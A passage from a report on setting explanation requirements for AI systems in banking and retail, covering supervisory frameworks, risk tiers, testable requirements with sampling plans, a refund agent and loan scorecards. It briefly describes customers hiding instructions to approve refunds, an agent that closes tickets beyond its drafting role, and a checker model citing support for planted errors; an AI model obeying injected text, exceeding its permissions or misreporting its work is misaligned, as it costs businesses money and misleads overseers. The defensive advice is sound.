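Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that testing a model once may not be enough if its outputs vary, or if updates or new prompts change its behaviour. The framework also covers whether the people overseeing a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises that banks may need records of approvals and interventions to show that they do. Such records would matter to a bank that claims Tier 2 on the grounds that an officer makes the decision. If the officer has accepted 996 of the last 1,000 recommendations, an examiner could reasonably treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

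The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Departing from it doesn't by itself justify a formal supervisory finding. It applies only to institutions the OCC supervises. American banks therefore have no binding supervisory standard for how well they must explain a generative model, but they must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

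### The dispute over how much is enough

These schemes rank uses by risk, but they mostly don't specify how good an explanation must be for the riskiest uses. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, not black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite her point that methods such as LIME and SHAP can be unfaithful to the model they are supposed to explain. With an interpretable scorecard, a bank can see from the calculation itself why it refused an applicant.

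Rudin's argument is strong for deciding on a loan once the bank has the applicant's figures, because a scorecard can make that decision. It doesn't work as well for reading the documents, since no simple model can reliably find a salary in payslips from hundreds of employers. If a language model extracted the figures and a scorecard decided, the decision would satisfy Rudin's rule. The bank could also apply the insurance supervisors' idea of using complex models as challengers, with a loan officer reviewing any file on which the language model disagreed with the scorecard.

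The Institute holds that better performance can sometimes justify less explanation. This applies only if performance actually improves, and the report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute says that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. A first step is to make developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones, an idea Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from the European Banking Authority. The comparison could cover scenarios with substantially different inputs.

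Suppose the bank makes that comparison on 10,000 past loans. The scorecard gets 900 wrong and the language model 840. They disagree on 300 loans, of which the language model gets 180 right and the scorecard 120. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, so the language model is unambiguously better. But the improvement is only 0.6 percentage points, so it may not be *significantly* better in the sense of justifying a waiver.

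The bank should then weigh the improvement against the number of misleading explanations. If it refuses 3,000 of the next 10,000 applicants and 15% of its refusal letters give a reason that made no clear difference to the decision, 450 people will receive a misleading explanation, compared with about 60 better decisions. The comparison with past loans also leaves out everyone the bank refused, so the improvement is least certain for the people who are owed an explanation. A waiver could still be worthwhile if the improvement were much larger, or if the model only set the order in which an officer reads the files.

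The law firm Debevoise sets a lower bar, asking an AI system to explain itself about as well as a person doing the same job. In the firm's own hiring, interviewers may want the same candidate for different reasons, and nobody can say exactly how much weight her grades or body language carried. The firm then imagines a tool that scores CVs from 1 to 10 and can show which two factors counted most, but not how it weighed them all. It asks whether this is any different from what we could expect of a human reviewer.

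The comparison would be fair if the tool could reliably name those two factors. However, the same post says that a language model's explanation of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate". That is too pessimistic, because self-explanations contain some information about the models that write them, but by the post's own account the bank couldn't rely on the tool to name the two factors. The bank would have to find them by changing the file and rerunning the model.

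Parity also doesn't account for scale. A biased loan officer affects the applicants whose files she reads, and someone she refuses may get a fairer decision from a colleague. A biased model can affect every applicant to the bank and to any other bank that uses it the same way, so the same bad explanation could hide thousands of wrong refusals.

When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, it can test the reasons it gives an applicant by running the application through the model a hundred times with different postcodes and counting the refusals. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember her earlier decision, so it has to rely on her recollection of why she refused. Requiring only the explanation a loan officer could offer would waste this advantage of models.

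## How can an organisation set explanation requirements for each use?

Rerunning a file a hundred times is worth doing for a loan decision, but not for a draft email. An organisation therefore has to decide for each use what its explanations must achieve and how it will check them, preferably before it builds or buys the system.

One public procedure is guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. *Reflecting on the first year* (Hackston, 2021) dates it to May 2020 and calls it a best practice document. Its six tasks, listed in the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake*, run from choosing which explanations matter most to presenting them to the person concerned. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because the law has changed. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* adds advice on systems that take actions. Neither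 document specifies how accurate an explanation has to be.

| Step | What published guidance covers | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the use and the model's role in the decision | Purpose, setting and people affected | Measuring how often staff change the output |
| 2. Rate severity, reversibility, scale and autonomy | The factors themselves | A rule for combining them |
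| 3. List the audiences and what each must be able to do | The audiences and the topics to explain | The task each reader must manage |
| 4. Write each need as a testable requirement | How to word it | The sample and the pass mark |
| 5. Choose a method whose evidence supports it | That the method should be reliable and accurate | A test on the organisation's own files |
| 6. If no method passes, redesign, add safeguards or do not deploy | The options | Their order, and what safeguards can't replace |
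| 7. Recheck when the system changes | That a change calls for a new assessment | What counts as a change, and which tests to repeat |

The proposals for filling the right-hand column are a synthesis of the evidence on methods and readers, and no regulator has endorsed them.

### Rating the use

For each use, the organisation should describe what goes into the model, what comes out and what happens next. If a bank's loan officers accept nearly all of the model's recommendations, the bank should describe the model as making the decision, even if its process chart shows otherwise.

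The Canadian guide distinguishes four levels of autonomy. A system may suggest options, draft an action for approval, act within permissions and report what it did, or keep adapting its actions as circumstances change.

A simple way to combine the ratings is to first set a low, medium or high tier based on the worst plausible harm to one person and how hard it would be to undo. The use moves up a tier if the model acts without approval, or if the same mistake could reach many people before anyone noticed. Human review can lower the tier only if a test with planted errors shows that reviewers catch them. Adding up points would be worse, because a low score for the number of people affected could offset a high score for irreversible harm.

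How much explanation people want depends on more than severity. Wired-Gov's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* reports that citizens' juries thought individual explanations were more important in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare, partly because people wanted to challenge decisions in those two areas. The tier should therefore set a minimum, and the organisation should require more where people are likely to contest the result.

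In the table, each tier also includes everything required of the tiers above it. Legal duties apply whatever the tier.

| Tier | Staff who use the output | Affected person | Engineer | Auditor and senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low:** minor harm, easily corrected | Which documents the model received, and its known weaknesses | The name of the member of staff responsible | Stored prompts and outputs for reported faults | An entry in a list of uses, with an owner |
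| **Medium:** moderate harm, or minor harm at scale or without approval | The passage or rule behind each answer or action | Notice that AI is involved, the passage or rule, and a way to reach a person | The full input and a log of actions for every case | Error rates from regular samples, and a log the system can't alter |
| **High:** serious or lasting harm | Each important figure beside its source, with doubtful ones marked | The main reasons, the figures behind them, what would change the result, and a human review | Stored cases to rerun after a change to the input or the system | A validation report with error rates for the stated reasons, results by group, and a named person who accepted the risk |

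### From a vague requirement to a testable one

The common requirement "Outputs must be explainable" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a system meets it. Engineers get little help in writing better requirements, according to *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which draws on a study at the lorry maker Daimler Truck. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) quotes a template, proposed by Köhl and others in 2019, for specifying the system, the audience, the situation, the thing to explain and the aspect of it that matters. "Outputs must be explainable" specifies only the system and part of the thing to explain.

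Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, surveyed 20 practitioners and chose ten properties of a well-written explanation requirement. For example, a requirement should cover only one thing, state who acts, what triggers the action and what should result, and include a measurable criterion. They examined a weak requirement that explanations should make a maths app's interface "easier to understand". It mentioned tooltips and error messages, but not which parts of the interface confused people or how to tell whether the confusion had gone. They left correctness off their list because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what readers need.

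A testable requirement for the bank's loan assessments could look like this:

> A reviewer can trace every factual claim in an assessment to a passage in the file. Each quarter, a reviewer who did not build the system picks one claim at random from each of 400 assessments and looks for a passage that supports it. The system passes if no more than three claims lack support. If it fails, officers check every claim by hand until the system passes.

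Taking one claim per assessment prevents a single bad file from producing a dozen failures. The numbers come from a standard calculation. If a share $p$ of all claims lack support, a plan that checks $n$ claims and tolerates $c$ failures passes the system with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose the bank considers 2% unsupported claims unacceptable and 0.5% good:

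| Plan | Chance of passing at 2% unsupported | Chance of passing at 0.5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, no failures allowed | 67% | 90% |
| 149 claims, no failures allowed | 5% | 47% |
| 400 claims, three failures allowed | 4% | 86% |

The first plan usually passes a bad system, and the second fails a good one about half the time. The third distinguishes good systems from bad ones fairly well, but it takes about 13 hours at two minutes per claim.

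A bank that wants to automate this checking, for example with another language model, should first plant errors and count how many the checker finds. It should test human reviewers the same way. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers planted errors in data taken from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 entries that the researchers had put in the wrong row or column, and gave page numbers in support of them.

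This requirement covers only whether the claims are true. If the bank also needs to know whether they caused the recommendation, it has to write a second requirement with a different test.

### Choosing a method, or changing the design

An organisation should choose an explanation method based on what the reader has to do. A reader who wants to verify a claim needs the source passage, which a citation can provide. To tell an applicant what would have changed the result, the bank has to rerun the file with changes or calculate the answer from a formula. Attribution scores are good enough for an engineer deciding where to look first. Published results can narrow the choice of method, but the bank has to run the final test on its own model and files.

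If no method passes, redesign is the best option because it can remove the need for the missing explanation. For example, a bank that can't explain how its model weighs overdrafts can stop using the model to weigh them. The next best option is to add safeguards. Monitoring and spending limits can partly make up for gaps in an engineer's or manager's knowledge of a system, but they can't replace an explanation owed to a refused applicant. If neither redesign nor safeguards are enough, the organisation shouldn't use the model for that purpose.

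### An internal drafting assistant

The bank's use of a model to turn notes into memos is low-tier because staff edit and sign each draft, the model can't send anything, and most mistakes are easy to correct. Authors still need to know which documents the model was given, because a memo based on last year's policy can look sound. They don't need attribution scores to fix a clumsy paragraph.

> When a user opens a draft, the assistant lists the documents it received. Each quarter, the system's owner checks the lists for 30 drafts against their stored prompts, and all 30 must match.

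Ordinary software makes the list, so a mismatch would be a programming fault. Such a fault would probably affect many drafts, so checking a small sample is enough to find it.

The assistant's low rating depends on staff actually editing its drafts. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's summaries of Portuguese companies' grant applications with the reviewers' own. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the summaries scored 0.77 when reviewers had worked without AI, and 0.99 on 11 later applications when reviewers had the model's help. The researchers regard this as a sign that reviews have become more standardised, but reviewers who simply copied the model's text would produce the same result. The bank should rate the assistant again if drafts start going out almost unchanged, or if staff begin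 using it for refusal letters or appraisals.

### A chatbot that answers from company documents

A customer asks a bank's chatbot what it costs to repay a mortgage early, and the model answers from passages that software fetches from the bank's terms. This is a medium-tier use because a wrong answer might cost one customer a modest sum, but the chatbot could repeat it to thousands of people before anyone noticed.

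The customer has to be able to check the answer. Few people open links to sources, so the chatbot should show the passage itself:

> Every statement about a price, deadline or condition appears beside a supporting passage from the version of the document in force. Each quarter, a reviewer checks one such statement from each of 400 conversations. No more than three of the 400 statements may lack support.

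The bank also needs the chatbot to follow the documents when they change, and can test this as it did with the 40% limit in its lending policy:

> Before each release, the bank makes 60 changes to figures in a test copy of its documents. The chatbot must give the new figure each time.

If the chatbot passes all 60 tests, the bank can be 95% confident that it ignores fewer than one change in twenty. The bank can run a similar test by deleting the answers to 60 questions from the documents. The chatbot should then say that it can't find the answer and offer to connect the customer to a person.

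### An agent that grants or refuses refunds

An online shop uses an agent (a model that can take actions through other software) to handle refund requests. The sums are small and the shop can reverse a wrong refusal, but the agent acts without human approval, so this use falls in the medium tier.

Refund policies often contain exceptions to exceptions. For example, a shop may refund anything within 30 days except sale items, but still refund sale items that are faulty, unless the customer caused the fault. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which promotes its authors' own rule engine, reports that leading language models make systematic errors on rules nested in this way. The engine scored perfectly, as expected, because it executes the same formal rules that define the right answers. This is also the reason to put a refund policy in ordinary code, which would execute the policy's rules directly.

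*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) sketches a design of this kind for small claims over defective products. A language model reads the messages and proposes facts such as dates and amounts, and then a separate program applies the version of the rules in force. For the shop, the log of one decision might read as follows:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts from records | Sale item, £42, delivered 3 September; request received 15 September |
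| Fact read by the model | Faulty: yes. Source: "the zip broke the first time I used it" |
| Rule and version | Rule 7, version 14: refund faulty sale items within 30 days |
| Action | Payment tool called at 10:14; payment system confirms £42 refunded |
| Approval | Not needed below £100 |

The customer's explanation comes straight from this log, and she can dispute any fact in it. The log doesn't show why the model read her message as describing a fault. To find out, an engineer would have to change the message and run the model again.

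The Canadian guide recommends keeping the log in a system that the agent can't change, and recording each tool's name, the time and the outcome. It advises against storing the raw details of each action unless oversight, security or program integrity requires them. For refunds, oversight requires recording the amount. The log should also record what the receiving system did, because the agent's own account of its work could miss this. In one of the guide's illustrations, an agent meant only to draft replies closes customers' tickets, because certain actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved.

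Customers can also attack the agent through their messages, for example by hiding an instruction to approve the refund. The guide advises treating outside text as data to analyse, never as instructions. When the rules are in code, a hidden instruction may still cause the model to get a fact wrong, but it can't change the policy.

The guide calls for human confirmation of actions that spend money or update records, unless the impact is low and the action is trivially reversible. A shop following this literally might have a person check payments but not refusals, because a refusal spends no money. Refusals are the decisions customers will contest, so they need at least as much checking as payments.

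For every decision, the log contains the facts, their sources, the rule, and the rule's version. Each night, software applies that rule to the logged facts, and every result must match the decision. Each month, a reviewer checks the logged facts for 160 refusals against the original messages and records. No more than three of these refusals may contain an error that changes the result.

If one refusal in twenty rested on such an error, the agent would pass the monthly check only about 4% of the time.

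### The loan decision in two designs

The bank can let the model recommend approval or refusal, or have the model extract figures from the documents and let a published scorecard decide. The second design, extract-then-score, changes what the bank can explain:

| Question | The model recommends | The model extracts, the scorecard decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted? | Those that reruns reveal; others may have counted too | Only the scorecard's inputs |
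| What were the main reasons? | An estimate from many reruns | The factors that lost the most points |
| What would change the result? | Reruns with altered documents | A short calculation |
| Why does this factor count? | Nobody can say with confidence | Past borrowers' repayment records |
| Did the postcode matter? | Needs thousands of paired files | Not directly, but another factor may stand in for it |
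| Are the figures right? | Compare them with the documents | Compare them with the documents |
| Why did the model misread a payslip? | Usually unknown | Usually unknown |

A scorecard gets its points from past loans. Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-BAAM*, use a standard measure called weight of evidence, which compares how common a feature is among borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted:

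$$\text{WOE} = \ln\frac{\text{share of repaying borrowers with the feature}}{\text{share of defaulting borrowers with the feature}}$$

If 10% of repaying borrowers and 30% of defaulting borrowers had three or more overdrafts in six months, the weight is $\ln(0.1/0.3) = -1.10$. If 60% of repaying borrowers and 30% of defaulting borrowers had none, the weight for no overdrafts is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The bank can publish these figures so that an applicant can see that overdrafts lowered her score and why.

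The limited evidence on lending doesn't suggest that the bank would lose accuracy by using a simple formula. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge from credit report data whether applicants were likely to default. It was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and labelled about 81% of applicants risky although only half were. The researchers then had the model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each applicant, such as whether revolving debt was above 40%. A formula that added up the weighted answers was right 69.0% of the time.

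The comparison gives the formula an advantage, because it was trained on 400 past cases while the model judging alone was given none. Even a formula based on word counts reached 62.3% after the same training. Each test set had only 100 applicants, and the study used one small model. The data were already neat figures, so an ordinary program could have answered the ten questions, and the study provides little evidence about reading messy payslips.

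Ng and colleagues started from bank statements for 611 Malaysian businesses seeking loans. They measured how often a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, where chance gives 50%. A simple formula scored 65% using application forms alone and 81% after adding features from the statements. It beat three methods that were more complex, which scored 66% to 68%. The test set contained only 37 defaults, so the exact figures could easily differ in another sample. A confidentiality agreement prevented the researchers from disclosing how they calculated the features. A bank that kept its calculations secret would lose most of the benefit, because applicants can't check a factor without knowing its definition.

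### Where extraction errors remain

In the extract-then-score design, the model can misread a document and cause a wrong decision that still comes with a precise explanation. Suppose an applicant earns £3,100 a month and repays £1,000 of debt, or 32% of her income. The scorecard gives 30 points for a ratio under 35% and 5 points for one over 45%. Her other factors add 38 points, so she should score 68 and pass the threshold of 60. If the model reads her salary as £2,100, the ratio becomes 48% and she fails with 43. Her rejection letter would correctly give the ratio as the main reason, even though the ratio was calculated from the wrong salary.

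Such errors are common enough to matter. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) tested models on medical ultrasound reports, and its best local model extracted 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers correctly, but did worse on free text and categories. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy on numbers would get all six numbers in a file right only 63% of the time. Loan documents may be easier or harder, so the bank has to measure its own error rate. Where layouts are predictable, the bank may not need a language model. In Ng and colleagues' tests, software that matched statements from six banks to known templates read the account details perfectly, while the best alternative, which used GPT-4.1, made errors in addresses.

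Arithmetic checks catch some mistakes automatically. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) checks government accounts by testing whether the extracted columns add up to the printed totals. On a bank statement, the opening balance plus payments in minus payments out must equal the closing balance, and the salary on the payslip should appear among the payments in. These checks won't reveal a missing statement, or a one-off bonus that the model has labelled as regular pay.

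The bank should also limit extraction to facts that need no judgement. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) combines language models with coded rules on when Dutch insolvency law can undo a transaction that harmed creditors. In one of its ten test cases, all three models wrongly found no proof that the debtor knew of the harm, and the rules then gave the wrong verdict. Deciding whether her income is irregular takes similar judgement, so it is safer to extract six monthly salaries and define irregularity in the scorecard, for example by comparing the lowest month with the average.

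Each figure needs a link to its source. *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which checks procurement offers in a similar way, keeps the supporting passage with some of the facts its model extracts. With such links, an officer can check a refusal quickly, and the letter to the applicant can include the page number for each figure.

If a language model turns the scorecard's points into a readable letter, the bank should supply the ranking of reasons, because *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* found that language models had difficulty deriving this ranking when the credit model was complex. The bank also needs a person to approve the letter's standard wording. In late 2025, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* found that no existing hybrid system of this kind could check whether a public agency's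 notices met their legal requirements.

The finished requirements for the loan case are:

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure in the scorecard matches the documents | One figure from each of 400 files, read afresh by someone who can't see the model's answer; separate samples for employed and self-employed applicants | No more than three errors in each sample |
| The letter gives the factors that lost the most points | Software recalculates every refusal | All match |
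| An applicant can find and challenge a wrong figure | 60 volunteers receive a fictional applicant's papers and a letter with the wrong salary | At least 48 find it and say how to challenge it |
| An officer confirms the figures before a refusal | The bank plants 60 errors over three months | Officers catch at least 54 |

Self-employed applicants need their own sample because their documents vary more, and a good overall result could hide a high error rate for them. The last two pass marks are judgements about what is tolerable, and a bank could reasonably set them higher.

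If the bank lets the model recommend instead, it has to replace the second test with the 60,000 reruns needed to check whether the stated reasons affect the result. It also has to repeat those reruns whenever the model changes. The scorecard is the better design for this use unless the model's recommendations prove far more accurate.

### A deployed example from Portugal

Marques and colleagues also describe a system that extracts facts and checks them. A Portuguese programme received about 80,000 applications for reimbursement of home improvements such as new windows, with an average of eleven documents per application. GPT-4o read the invoices and declarations, and software compared the results with what each applicant had entered. The reviewer's screen marked matches as needing no check and differences as needing a manual check. About 10% of the documents were in unsupported formats, so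 the system notified reviewers that it had left these for them to check.

In a test on 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the individual checks, and 88% of the outputs were accurate. After launch, reviewers worked about 20% faster, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. The researchers take the fall in appeals as a sign of fewer mistakes. But the study had no control group, and the later claims may have been simpler. Some reviewers also lost confidence in the tool after minor errors and false alerts.

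This is evidence that extraction with visible checks can work in a large public programme. It doesn't show that applicants understood the decisions about them any better, because nobody measured that. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* links to an impact assessment tool, a guide to peer review and a public register of AI systems. Other organisations can copy these, but their publication likewise doesn't show that they improved anyone's explanation.

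### Records, contracts and staff time

For each loan decision, the bank should store the documents and prompt exactly as the model received them, the model and scorecard versions, the extracted figures and the pages they came from, any corrections by an officer, the points and the letter. For the system as a whole, it should keep the tier and the reasons for it, the test plans and the date it wrote them, and the results, including failures. In its guidance, the ICO also asks organisations to document why they prioritised some explanations over others. These records contain a lot of personal data, so the bank needs to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

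Some of what the bank needs is in the provider's hands. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends reporting duties, audit rights and performance warranties for high-risk purchases, and says it is unreasonable to demand them for low-risk ones. Its author works for a software supplier, which has an interest in lighter terms, but the drafting assistant really doesn't need an audit clause. For that, a fact sheet on the tool's purpose, data, human oversight and storage would do. For the loan system, the bank could ask for:

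| Term | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| A fixed model version, and three months' notice before it ends | To test the replacement before switching |
| Notice of any other change that could affect outputs | To know when to repeat its tests |
| Access to token probabilities and the fullest available reasoning | To investigate doubtful cases |
| The right to test the model and show the results to regulators | To support its explanations |
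| A description of the training data and known weaknesses | To judge whether the model suits loan documents |
| Help with investigations, by a deadline | To answer an applicant or a regulator in time |

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for model providers includes a documentation form, which is a useful starting point for the fifth term. A small bank may not get all of this from a large provider. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, where the version changes only when the bank changes it.

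Writing the requirements takes little time, but checking takes far longer. Obaidi and colleagues' six participants needed just under two minutes to write each requirement by hand, although the researchers had already told them what the reader needed. If the bank refuses 1,000 people a month and an officer spends one minute on each of six figures, checking takes 100 hours a month, about two thirds of a full-time job. The two quarterly samples of 400 figures each add about 27 hours, at two minutes per figure. The Canadian guide advises planning these hours in advance and allowing for reviewers' fatigue, because a tired officer who confirms every figure uses those hours without catching errors.

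### When the system changes

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, especially one that updates automatically. The safest definition for the bank covers anything that could alter an explanation: the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the tools and permissions, the rules or scorecard, and the kinds of files applicants send.

The bank can store 200 files with figures that people have verified, and test each planned change on them before adopting it. If the new version misreads more files than the old one, the bank keeps the old one while it investigates. Running a smaller set of 20 files every week may reveal a change that the provider didn't announce. The bank should add new files regularly, because next year's payslips may look different and the provider or the bank's engineers may otherwise tune the system to the stored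 files.
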